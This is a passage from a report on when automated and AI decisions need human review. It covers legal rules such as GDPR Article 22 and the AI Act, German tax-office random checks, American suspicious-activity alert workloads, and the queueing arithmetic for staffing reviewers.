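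| Pay a known supplier up to \$10,000 | Usually, if the supplier cooperates | Software, up to \$50,000 a day |
| Pay a new supplier | Often not | A person |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, but not the payments made meanwhile | A person |

Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, recommends using reversibility to decide when agents in general need human review. If a script can undo a mistake within seconds, Blake considers it defensible to let the agent act alone. If the mistake carries legal or financial liability, a person must check first. However, an agent's steps add up. Blake warns that one misread instruction can put bad data into dozens of connected systems before any alarm goes off, and undoing it all takes much longer than undoing any single step.

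A company can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. If the invoice agent's payments go out an hour after it approves them, an employee who notices something odd can still cancel them. This takes less staff time than having someone approve every payment, but it helps only if someone looks at the payments during that hour.

### How many companies bar agents from some decisions

In the third quarter of 2026, 49% of the companies in a regular American survey by KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not decide alone. The survey does not show which decisions these are, or whether software enforces the ban or a policy document only states it.

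Blake reports that a KPMG survey released in October found the share of technology companies with such bans had risen from 22% to 67% in a single quarter. KPMG's own summary of the third quarter gives the 49% figure for all sectors but no separate one for technology.

The 67% is plausible, because KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* (2026), from April, put the share of technology companies at 64%. The 22% is harder to believe, because it would mean that about two-thirds of those bans disappeared in the spring and came back by the autumn. KPMG's *Q2 2026 AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026), where the 22% should appear, has no figure on the subject. KPMG did find that the share of organisations requiring a person to validate agents' outputs rose from 22% in early 2025 to 63% in early 2026. Blake may have mixed up the two questions, or KPMG may have changed its wording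 between quarters. The second-quarter survey had 100 respondents from technology, and with samples of that size a move from 64% to 67% could easily be chance. The safest reading is that about two-thirds of large American technology companies had such bans throughout 2026.

Technology companies in the second-quarter survey also reported what makes them override an AI output. Of these companies, 51% named a conflict with legal requirements, 45% a confidence or quality score below a set limit, and 40% a risk threshold. And 23% decide case by case, with no formal criteria.

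### Decisions that the law reserves for people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree, as the refusal of a loan typically does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

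In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to let a company use the contract exception even where an employee could have made the decision.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by putting an employee at the end of the process. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave only a general outline and argued that it had just supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have owed her an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA said it had made no decision.

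TechDispatch offers no legal interpretation, but its practical advice goes the same way. Where employees rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. One example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate how likely suspects were to reoffend. Officers took the final decision and frequently followed the rating. In another example, Poland's job centres used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different amounts of help. Advisers could override the software on paper, but they had heavy caseloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or even forbade overrides. (How often reviewers approve things out of routine is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

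Britain has moved away from the EU model. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with new articles, in force since February 2026. They define an automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result when judging whether involvement was meaningful. Organisations may now take such decisions in most circumstances, though strict conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In most cases, British law now requires human review only after the decision and only if somebody asks, so the number of reviews depends on how many people know they can ask.

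Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article requires a person to approve each decision only for some uses of biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match.

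These duties are not yet in force, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, shortly before they were due to apply on 2 August. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk, but the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the invented bank's payment model even then.

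Some laws restrict automated refusals more than automated approvals. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make those decisions, but the law does not stop software from approving a request. A similar Texas rule, passed in 2025, bars automated systems from making an adverse decision even in part. German data protection law has a milder rule for insurance, which lets an insurer settle a claim automatically when the customer gets what they asked for.

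Such a law removes the upper threshold, above which the software would decline a request automatically. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a day, and its software would approve 8,500 and deny 1,500. Clinicians must then decide all 1,500, including those whose scores leave almost no doubt, so the straight-through rate cannot exceed 85%. The insurer can reduce this work only by approving more requests or by getting fewer bad ones, for instance by telling doctors beforehand what it covers. The law also gives the insurer a reason to approve cheap but doubtful requests automatically, which may suit patients.

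There is a good argument for this one-sidedness. A wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment, and many people never appeal, whereas the insurer bears the cost of a wrongful approval and the patient rarely complains. But while the law requires a clinician to make the decision, it cannot by itself ensure that the clinician reads the file.

### Random checks and their arithmetic

Random checks are the most direct remedy for selective labels, since scores, novelty detectors and limits all pick out cases for a reason.

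The arithmetic is simple when the checks find nothing wrong. If the true error rate is $r$, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen cases are all correct is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 checks without an error, $r$ is 0.99%. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The total number of cases hardly matters, so 300 checks are about as informative for ten million payments as for 100,000.

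If the checks do find an error, the bank needs more of them to reach the same conclusion:

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed if none finds an error | Checks needed if one does | Reviewer hours for a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 499 |
| 0.02% | 14,977 | about 23,700 | 2,496 |

(The last column assumes ten minutes per check.)

For the invented bank, 300 checks are close to useless, because only about 0.02% of the payments that go straight through at the middle threshold are faulty. A clean sample would show that the rate is below 1%, but 1% would be nearly 1,000 faulty payments a day, five times the total number of faulty payments the bank receives. At 300 checks a day, the bank would take 50 days to collect the 15,000 or so it needs, and by then fraudsters might have changed their methods.

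Random checks are far more informative where errors are common. If software wrongly decides 3% of benefit claims, a random sample of 300 decisions will contain about nine errors, and only about one such sample in 10,000 will contain none.

The calculation also treats all errors alike, and a sample of payments consists mostly of small ones. Financial auditors often give each pound or dollar the same chance of selection instead, which makes a £50,000 payment a thousand times as likely to be selected as a £50 one. The resulting bound applies to the share of money in error.

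The formula also assumes that checkers recognise every wrong decision they look at. If they spot only a share $q$ of the errors, the bound rises to about $3/(nq)$. Then 300 clean checks rule out only error rates above 2% if $q$ is 50%, or above 10% if $q$ is 10%. Careless checking makes the system look better because it produces clean samples, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. The German tax offices have had this problem for years.

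### The German income tax system

Section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code, which dates from a 2016 reform, allows tax offices to assess income tax entirely by computer, using the taxpayer's return and other information they hold, unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can provide such a reason themselves by writing in a field of the return meant for matters that need an official's attention.

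Section 88(5) lets the offices use a risk management system to decide which cases need closer review, and sets minimum conditions for it. The system must select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full. Officials must also examine the cases it flags, and must be able to choose others for full examination themselves. The authorities must regularly check whether the system works as intended. They may not publish details that could endanger fair taxation, presumably because taxpayers could learn which claims go unexamined.

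The system checks each return for risks, such as income or expenses that the taxpayer is declaring for the first time, or figures that differ sharply from the year before. If it finds none, the tax notice can go out without an official reading the return. If it finds any, it issues notes on what to check, and officials are generally supposed to deal only with those notes. A referral therefore usually concerns a few items, whereas officials are supposed to examine a randomly selected return in full.

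Most returns still reach an official. The federal government gave parliament the national figures in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025):

| Year | Income tax cases handled fully automatically |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.9% |
| 2023 | 14.3% |
| 2024 | 16.7% |

The government does not publish figures for individual states without their consent, but Baden-Württemberg has disclosed its own. According to members of its parliament, who asked about the remark, the finance minister had said that AI systems already handled 18% of returns. The ministry's reply, in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026), confirmed that 18% of returns were processed fully automatically in 2025 but stated that AI had no part in this. The risk management system had selected none of these returns for an official to handle. The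 state's tax offices use AI only for tasks such as research and summarising public information.

The members also asked whether taxpayers could refuse automatic processing. The ministry answered that the law does not provide for consent, because the processing is based on statute, and that the tax offices inform people through general notices on their websites. Taxpayers keep their rights to information and to object.

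The system has gone wrong in the random cases. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, 2020) reports on an audit of four tax offices in Rhineland-Palatinate by the state's court of audit. The auditors examined 1,164 assessments, of which 488 had come from the random selection, and found deficiencies in 293 of those 488 (60%). They saw no difference in scope or depth between how officials handled random cases and how they handled cases where they only had to work through a few notes.

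The auditors counted a case as deficient if the tax bill was wrong, or if an official had failed to clarify the facts and this might have affected the tax. After subtracting almost €9,000 in overcharges, the offices had set tax more than €175,000 too low in total. They had also not properly examined almost €2.1 million in income and deductions. Officials had made enquiries in only one random case in five, even though taxpayers now keep most of their receipts at home and send them in only on request. Officials had skipped even simple checks on doubtful claims, such as checking the distance between a taxpayer's home and workplace.

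In almost 40% of the cases that the auditors examined, officials or systems had also recorded the taxpayer's original figures incorrectly or under the wrong heading. Where an official had changed a figure, the record did not show it. This makes it impossible to compare what the taxpayer declared with what the official accepted, which is the whole point of a random check.

Federal-state working groups use such results to decide which risk rules to change and which undetected risks to cover. Most of the analyses they receive concern random cases, so if officials overlook errors in those cases, the groups will conclude that the filter misses little. The Rechnungshof added that its findings matched those of auditors in Bavaria and Berlin.

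The sample was large enough to measure the filter. Rhineland-Palatinate had been selecting 3% of cases at random and cut this to 2%, the level in the other states, from the 2018 tax year. Its offices handle more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2% is about 26,000. By the rule of three, a tenth of that number would be enough to detect an error rate of about 0.1%, if officials examined each case properly. The state would probably learn more about the filter from 2,600 thorough examinations than from 26,000 superficial ones. But the tax administration told the auditors that the random selection also serves prevention, and a smaller sample might deter fewer people.

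The Rechnungshof wanted clear instructions telling officials to examine the whole return with no minimum amounts, ask for the necessary documents and record their reasoning. Officials were not to accept a claim just because it seemed "credible and plausible". The Rechnungshof also wanted section heads to sign off randomly selected cases.

The state's tax administration replied that officials had handled most of the audited cases before it trained them, and that they were now changing returns more often. It agreed to review its instructions. It rejected the sign-off proposal because the proposal did not fit a national approval scheme then in preparation, and it disputed the auditors' view that its standard analyses were inadequate. The Rechnungshof accepted that the administration had acted on the demand for full examinations but left three demands open: detailed instructions, the involvement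 of section heads, and close study of enough individual cases.

A similar argument in Bavaria lasted longer. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), by the Bavarian court of audit (ORH), records the exchange that followed the court's 2022 report. In November 2022 the finance ministry decided against special quality teams for random cases because, it said, there was no evidence across the states that such teams improved the work. The ORH pointed out that only North Rhine-Westphalia had any, so evidence across the states could not be expected. It insisted that the handling of random cases had to improve considerably.

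In June 2023 a committee of the Bavarian parliament asked for concrete measures. The ministry reported in November 2024 that it had discussed the matter at a conference of senior risk managers and in training courses to raise awareness in the tax offices. The ORH then noted that the ministry had largely addressed its concerns. Neither gave a new count of how many randomly selected returns officials had examined in full.

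## How the rate and type of anomalies set the reviewers' workload

Tax officials in Rhineland-Palatinate did not properly examine all of their randomly selected returns. An organisation can work out how many hours of review a new rule or random check would require before adding it.

### The workload formula

For each type of referral $k$, let $N_k$ be the number of cases a day that the rule or check covers, $r_k$ the share of them it refers, and $\tau_k$ the average handling time. The daily workload is

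$$W = \sum_k N_k\, r_k\, \tau_k.$$

Suppose the invented bank's score catches 90% of the 200 faulty payments, as it did at the middle threshold earlier, but wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones instead of 1%. The bank then refers 180 faulty payments and 1,996 sound ones, so only 8.3% of the 2,176 referrals are faulty. Reviewing them all at six minutes each takes about 218 hours. If a reviewer spends six hours of an eight-hour day on referrals and the rest on breaks, meetings and training, the bank needs about 36 reviewers.

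Other types of referral add to this. With the 100 unfamiliar payments a day from the novelty detector and 300 random checks, the sum looks like this (the handling times are assumed):

| Type of referral | Payments covered | Referral rate | Handling time | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100,000 | 2.176% | 6 minutes | 218 |
| Novelty | 100,000 | 0.1% | 20 minutes | 33 |
| Random check | 100,000 | 0.3% | 10 minutes | 50 |
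| Total | | | | 301 |

The novelty detector and the random checks together pick out only 0.4% of payments, but they take more than a quarter of the reviewers' time and raise the number of reviewers from 36 to 50. The calculations below cover only the referrals by score.

### Why fewer faults barely reduce the work

It seems natural that a bank with half as many faulty payments would need far fewer reviewers. It would not, because most of the referred payments are sound:

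| Change | Referrals a day | Change in referrals | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,176 | | 218 |
| Half as many faulty payments | 2,088 | –4% | 209 |
| No faulty payments at all | 2,000 | –8% | 200 |
| Half the false-flag rate | 1,178 | –46% | 118 |

The bank would still need 33 reviewers even if there were no fraud and no customer mistakes. Preventing these faults is worthwhile because it avoids losses, but it does little to shorten the review queue.

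Halving the false-flag rate saves 46% only if the system still catches 90% of the faulty payments. Doing both requires a better detector or better data rather than a higher threshold.

Let $p$ again be the faulty share of all payments, $d$ the share of faulty payments that the system flags, and $f$ the share of sound ones. The share of referrals that are truly faulty is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

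Dividing the handling time by this share gives the reviewing time for each faulty payment found. At the bank this is 6 minutes divided by 8.3%, or about 73 minutes. If only 20 payments a day were faulty, the share would fall to 0.9% and the reviewing time per fault would rise to more than 11 hours, even if the software and the reviewers' speed stayed the same.

These figures assume that faulty and sound payments take equally long to review. In practice, a reviewer may release a sound payment after one phone call but need half an hour for a fraudulent one. If each faulty payment took 30 minutes, the 180 faulty ones would take 90 of 290 hours, and halving their number would save 15% of the work instead of 4%. A bank should therefore measure handling time separately for payments that reviewers release and those they stop.

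### Slow cases and review in tiers

A small share of slow cases can take up much of reviewers' time. If a tenth of the bank's referrals take 45 minutes and the rest still take six, the average rises from 6 to 9.9 minutes and total work rises by 65%, to 359 hours. The 218 slow cases take 163 of those hours, nearly half. The bank then needs 60 reviewers, but a manager who planned only for the typical six-minute case would hire 36.

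Real handling times vary even more. According to an article in the National Law Review, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, estimated in 2020 that a report on suspicious activity could take from 20 minutes to several days, depending largely on its complexity. The average can also rise over time as automation removes the easy cases.

Many organisations deal with this by reviewing in tiers. First-tier reviewers look at every referral, close the simple ones and pass the rest to specialists. Suppose a first-tier reviewer at the bank needs two minutes to recognise a slow case and pass it on. The first tier then has 203 hours of work a day and the specialists have 163, for a total of 366 hours, 7 more than without tiers. But the bank needs only about 27 people with the skills for the hard cases, and a six-minute case no longer waits behind several 45-minute ones.

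Tiers do save time where every case would otherwise get a full investigation. Suppose a first look takes $\tau_1$, a full investigation takes $\tau_2$, and the first tier closes a share $g$ of the cases. The average time per case is $\tau_1 + (1-g)\tau_2$, which is less than $\tau_2$ whenever

$$g > \frac{\tau_1}{\tau_2}.$$

If a first look takes five minutes and an investigation takes an hour, the first tier saves as much time as it uses when it closes just one case in twelve. If it closes nine in ten, the average time per case falls from 60 minutes to 11.

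First-tier reviewers may close cases they should have passed on, and no specialist will see those cases. If the reviewers wrongly release 10% of the 180 faulty payments, the bank stops at most 81% of all faulty payments rather than 90%.

### Waiting time and utilisation

So far the calculation has matched average work with average capacity, which isn't enough to keep the queue short because referrals arrive irregularly. When few come in, reviewers sit idle, and they can't use that time on the referrals that arrive in the next busy hour.

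For a single reviewer with randomly timed referrals and handling times that vary a good deal, the average wait before review starts is

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{u}{1-u}\,\tau,$$

where $u$ is utilisation. With a handling time of six minutes, the average wait is 24 minutes at 80% utilisation, 54 minutes at 90%, nearly two hours at 95% and almost five hours at 98%. Adding three percentage points of work to a reviewer who is already 95% busy makes customers wait about three hours longer.

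Uneven handling times lengthen the wait further. The general formula multiplies the result by $(1+v^2)/2$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of handling time divided by its average. This factor is 0.5 if every case takes equally long and 1.2 for the bank's mixture of 6-minute and 45-minute cases, so customers would wait 2.4 times as long with the mixture at the same utilisation and average handling time.

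Referrals wait much less when a team shares one queue, because a referral waits only when every reviewer is busy. The average wait is very roughly the single-reviewer figure divided by the number of reviewers on duty, so it still rises steeply as utilisation approaches 100%.

### Staffing for a target wait

The bank can calculate how many reviewers it needs for a given wait using a method that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges in 1917. Its 2,176 referrals over an eight-hour day come to 272 an hour. At six minutes each, they would keep an average of $a = 27.2$ reviewers busy.

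Let $n$ be the number of reviewers at their desks. A spreadsheet can start with $B_0 = 1$ and calculate, for each number $j$ from 1 up to $n$,

$$B_j = \frac{a\,B_{j-1}}{j + a\,B_{j-1}}.$$

With $u = a/n$, the chance that a referral has to wait at all is

$$P = \frac{B_n}{1 - u(1 - B_n)}.$$

The average wait is $P\tau/(n-a)$, and the share of referrals that wait longer than a time $T$ is $P\,e^{-(n-a)T/\tau}$. The bank raises $n$ until that share is small enough.

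Each reviewer is at a desk for six hours out of eight, so the bank has to employ a third more people than it needs at their desks:

| Reviewers at desks | Reviewers employed | Utilisation | Average wait | Started within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 36 | 101% | Keeps growing | |
| 28 | 38 | 97% | 6 minutes | 57% |
| 29 | 39 | 94% | 2 minutes | 86% |
| 30 | 40 | 91% | 1 minute | 95% |
| 32 | 43 | 85% | 20 seconds | over 99% |

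The 36 reviewers from the workload formula are slightly too few, and about 16 payments are left over every day. If the bank wants reviewers to start on 95% of referrals within five minutes, it needs 40 reviewers. Beyond that, extra staff make hardly any difference on an ordinary day.

Large teams need proportionally less slack than small ones. A bank with a tenth of the referrals would need five reviewers at their desks to meet the same target, and they would be busy only 54% of the time. For the same reason, if the large bank split its referrals into ten equal queues for ten kinds of specialist, it would need 50 people at their desks instead of 30. The specialists would have to be a good deal faster or more accurate to justify separate queues.

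The method assumes that referrals arrive at the same average rate all day. Payments usually have busy hours and days, such as the end of the month, so a bank should do the calculation for each hour and schedule shifts to match. The method also assumes that referrals arrive independently, which is often untrue.

### When anomalies arrive in bursts

If referrals were independent, the bank would get between about 240 and 304 an hour 95% of the time. An hour with 400 would almost never happen by chance, so the referrals in such an hour probably share a cause, such as a broken data feed or a new fraud.

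Suppose the feed for checking payees' names fails for an hour, and the system refers 10% of payments during that time because it can't complete the check. The bank gets 1,250 referrals instead of 272, which means 98 extra hours of work. With 30 reviewers at their desks and 27.2 busy on average, the team has only 2.8 hours to spare in each hour. The time it needs to catch up is

$$\frac{\text{extra work}}{n - a} = \frac{98}{2.8} = 35 \text{ hours},$$

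or more than four working days. A payment that arrives just after the failure waits about three hours, when the usual wait is one minute. With 34 reviewers at their desks, the team would catch up in less than two days. The four extra people would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day.

If the feed stays down all day, the backlog reaches 760 hours and the last payments wait more than three working days. The bank would miss the British next-business-day deadline for establishing grounds for suspicion. Reviewers shouldn't work through such a backlog case by case, because once the feed is back, the software can repeat the failed check on the whole batch and release the payments that pass.

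A spreading fraud is harder to clear in this way. If the number of faulty payments doubles to 400 a day and the system still catches 90% of them, referrals rise by only 8%, but utilisation rises from 91% to 98% and the average wait from about one minute to about nine. If each of the 180 extra frauds caught takes half an hour to review because the fraudster has coached the customer to answer the bank's questions, the team falls behind by 67 hours of work every day. The bank then has to find more reviewers or refer fewer payments, and the next section covers how it could choose.

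### Alerts and reports at American banks

American banks have published some of the few large-scale figures on alerts. They must send FinCEN a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect a crime involving more than a certain amount, and a currency transaction report (CTR) for most cash transactions above \$10,000. Money Laundering News' *Federal Register Notice Implicates Debate Over BSA Reporting Burden* lists the stages that FinCEN distinguishes: maintaining a monitoring system, reviewing its alerts, turning some alerts into cases for fuller investigation, and deciding which cases to report.

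In 2017, 19 large banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*. The banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about \$2.4 billion to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires these reports. That comes to \$150 an alert, but the money also paid for other work, such as checking customers' identities.

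The institute represents large banks and campaigns for lighter rules, so it had a reason to publicise a heavy burden. The figures are also nearly a decade old.

The middle tier appears to filter out most alerts. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020), a law firm's newsletter, reports that a 2018 paper by the same institute found that 42% of the alerts that became cases ended in a SAR. If this describes the same banks, they turned roughly 1.5 million of their 16 million alerts into cases, and reviewers closed the other nine in ten at the first look.

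Estimates of the time involved differ widely. Sidley reports that FinCEN put the evaluation of 5.56 million cases at 1.8 million hours, or about 20 minutes each. *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, from the securities industry trade association SIFMA, reports that banks say a suspicious activity report (SAR) takes them 21.41 hours, against FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. Much of the gap is probably because FinCEN's 2020 estimate left out the monitoring system, the review of alerts and the work of turning alerts into cases. If banks still reviewed 25 alerts per SAR, 21.41 hours would be about 51 minutes per alert.

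The usefulness of this work is harder to measure. At the banks in the 2017 survey that kept records, law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of SARs. At 25 alerts per report, this suggests that roughly one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. But investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so the banks see only part of the use. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts more than 63.9 million such searches in a year. In 88.6% of the cases opened by the tax authority's criminal investigators, the main subject already appeared in at least one filing, but only 11.7% of their investigations started from a filing. Reports seem to help existing investigations more often than they start new ones.

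Sanctions screening is an extreme case of the base-rate problem. When the surveyed banks checked wire transfers, customers and related parties against American sanctions lists, the median for true matches was 0.00004%, and some banks found no true customer matches. If this is a share of everything they screened, it is one in 2.5 million. At that rate, a bank with 100,000 payments a day would find a true match about every 25 days. If its software wrongly flagged just 0.1% of payments, reviewers would clear about 2,500 false alerts for each true match. They can't stop checking, because the law forbids the bank to process the payment that is a true match.

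A legislature or regulator can cut the number of reports by raising the amounts that trigger them. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives FinCEN's estimate of the effect of doubling both thresholds in 2018, to \$20,000 for cash transactions and \$10,000 for suspicious ones. Banks would have filed 65% fewer CTRs and 21% fewer SARs. Industry associations told GAO they supported such a change, while law enforcement agencies generally feared losing information they needed.

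These percentages are of reports, not hours of work. A CTR is mostly a form, whereas a SAR comes at the end of an investigation, so the 21% reduction in SARs might have saved more working time than the 65% reduction in CTRs. But the saving on SARs would depend on whether banks also stopped reviewing the smaller alerts.

Filings have since risen. FinCEN received 4.3 million SARs in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in 2025, while CTRs rose from 20.6 to 21.5 million. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million SARs for 2025, about 2.2 million of them from banks, savings associations and credit unions. A different year-end would hardly explain so large a gap, but 2025 is a record in both sets of figures. Neither set counts alerts, so it's unclear whether banks still review 25 alerts per report.

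### How American reporting rules are changing

In October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators published answers to four questions about suspicious activity reports (FinCEN, 2025). The answers clarify existing duties and were meant to stop banks from spending effort on reports that don't help investigators. Each answer could reduce a different part of the reviewers' workload.

A cash transaction close to \$10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report (SAR). Banks watch for these transactions because customers sometimes split a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid a currency transaction report (CTR), a practice called structuring. In the 2017 survey, structuring accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks that recorded alerts by type. The saving from no longer reviewing transactions only because they are close to \$10,000 will be smaller than that, because banks must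 still report structuring when they suspect it.

Banks also don't have to review a customer again after filing a SAR to see whether the suspicious activity has continued, according to the text on the Federal Reserve's website. A bank that had been doing so every 90 days could drop about four reviews a year for each customer.

A bank also does not have to record why it decided not to file a report. If it wants a record, a concise statement is generally enough except in complex investigations, as Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains. This could matter most, because the great majority of alerts end without a report. Saving two minutes on each would have freed about half a million hours a year at the 19 surveyed banks. But the bank would lose notes it could use to improve its rules.

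Whether banks do less depends on the examiners who inspect them. In *Testimony of John Court*, Court (2026) presented the large banks' case to a House subcommittee in May as the Bank Policy Institute's general counsel. He said that penalties for accidental omissions give banks a strong incentive to report too much, and that examiners still expect exhaustive documentation. He asked FinCEN to turn the four answers into a binding rule and to raise the SAR thresholds. His account fits the cost rule. A bank is penalized for a missing report, while much of the burden of a useless one falls on investigators, so the bank will file more reports than is best overall.

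A wider reform is still only a proposal. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed new requirements for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, with comments due by 9 June. Banks could move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk customers and activities. According to FinCEN's summary, once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank ran it, and would have to consult FinCEN first. If examiners followed this, missing a low-risk case would have less serious consequences for a bank, and it could raise its thresholds for such cases. The proposal would not itself change the dollar thresholds.

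The other banking regulators issued matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve issued its own in July. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a 26 October review by the law firm Morrison Foerster, still describes all of them as proposals.

The same review describes two September changes that affect reviewers more directly. Regulators confirmed that banks may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds without breaching SAR secrecy, which might let reviewers settle some cases with a phone call. FinCEN also renewed an order that requires money services businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions between \$1,000 and \$10,000. Such an order greatly increases the number of reports, but FinCEN narrowed this one from whole counties in Texas and New Mexico to particular postcodes and dropped California and Arizona.

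### Fewer alerts in a Rwandan mobile-money study

Better software can also reduce the workload, but comparing workloads means little without also comparing what the software misses. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, designed a monitoring system for Rwanda's mobile-money services and tested it against fixed rules. They had no Rwandan data, so they used SAML-D, an artificial dataset of 9.5 million transactions, of which about 0.1% represent laundering.

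They trained their models on the earlier transactions and tested them on the last 1.43 million, which included about 1,697 cases of laundering. The fixed rules, which flagged unusually large amounts and transfers between banks in different countries, raised about 152,000 alerts and caught 525 of the laundering cases. The best single model, with a threshold meant to make 90% of its alerts correct, raised 72 alerts and caught 64 cases, missing 96% of the laundering.

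Nahimana and Gaba estimated the staff needed by assuming 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per analyst per day. For five million transactions a day, the strict model needs about 14 analysts. The same assumptions would give nearly 30,000 for the rules, which they call "infeasible". They describe the difference as a reduction in work of roughly three orders of magnitude.

Most of that reduction comes from looking for less. The study also gives the share of laundering that the model would catch if analysts reviewed its highest-scoring 1% or 5% of transactions, which allows a fairer comparison:

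| Method | Alerts in the test | Laundering found | Share found | Analysts for 5 million transactions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 152,464 | 525 | 31% | 29,700 |
| Model, top 5% | 71,284 | about 580 | 34% | 13,900 |
| Model, top 1% | 14,257 | about 236 | 14% | 2,800 |
| Model, strict threshold | 72 | 64 | 3.8% | 14 |

At a similar detection rate, the model cuts the work by a little more than half compared with the rules. The improvement is real but far short of a thousandfold, and finding a third of the laundering would still take an impossible number of analysts. The rules are also a weak baseline, since they flag more than one transaction in ten.

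The 14 analysts would be too few for the system that Nahimana and Gaba propose, which sorts transactions into four bands by score. The top band corresponds to the strict threshold and has about 0.5 alerts per 10,000 transactions. The next band, meant to be the analysts' daily working queue, has about three per 10,000. At 20 minutes per alert, these two bands would require about 97 analysts. A third band, which gets a lighter check, would add another 10,000 alerts a day. Nahimana and Gaba also mention an hour's investigation for each alert, which would triple the two-band team.

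Nahimana and Gaba acknowledge the low detection rate. They say that the tool picks out the alerts most likely to be laundering, and that outside tips, shared intelligence and audits have to find the rest. They also warn that the numbers will not carry over to real mobile-money data. The model missed 51 laundering transactions of 50,000 or more, in the dataset's currency units, so they are less careful when they say it reliably catches laundering in large transactions. Even if all 64 cases it caught had been that large, it would have found only 56% of the large ones.

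## Deciding what to refer when reviewers are overloaded

When the name-checking feed failed for an hour, the invented bank's 30 reviewers needed 35 hours to catch up. If the system refers one more payment at the worst point of that backlog, that payment's customer waits about three hours. The review also takes a reviewer six minutes, so each of the roughly 9,500 customers whose payments join the queue over the next 35 hours waits about 12 seconds longer. Together, those customers wait an extra 32 hours.

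If an hour of waiting costs \$1 per payment, a referral that adds 35 hours of waiting in total costs \$35 in delay, on top of \$8 for the review. With \$200 at stake and reviewers who get 1% of cases wrong, the bank should raise its threshold for referral from a 5% chance of a fault to 22.5%. A payment with a 10% chance of being faulty would normally go to a reviewer, but during the backlog the bank should let it through, because the expected cost is \$20, compared with \$45 for referring it.

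A fixed threshold also leaves reviewers idle in quiet hours. The bank pays them anyway, so one more review costs it almost nothing, and even the payment to the builder, with its 3% chance of a fault, is worth a phone call.

### A threshold that rises with the queue

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, turn this into a general rule. In their model, at most one case arrives per period, referred cases join a single queue, and every waiting case costs a fixed amount per period. The system should refer a case when

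$$pC > c + W(b).$$

Here $p$, $C$ and $c$ are the error probability, error cost and review cost from the basic cost rule. $W(b)$ is the expected cost of all the extra waiting that one more case causes when $b$ cases are already in the queue. The rule has no term for reviewers' mistakes because the model assumes they make none.

$W(b)$ is awkward to calculate because it depends on how many cases the system will refer later, which in turn depends on $W$. Saketos and colleagues avoid this circularity by fixing a final period and working backwards from it.

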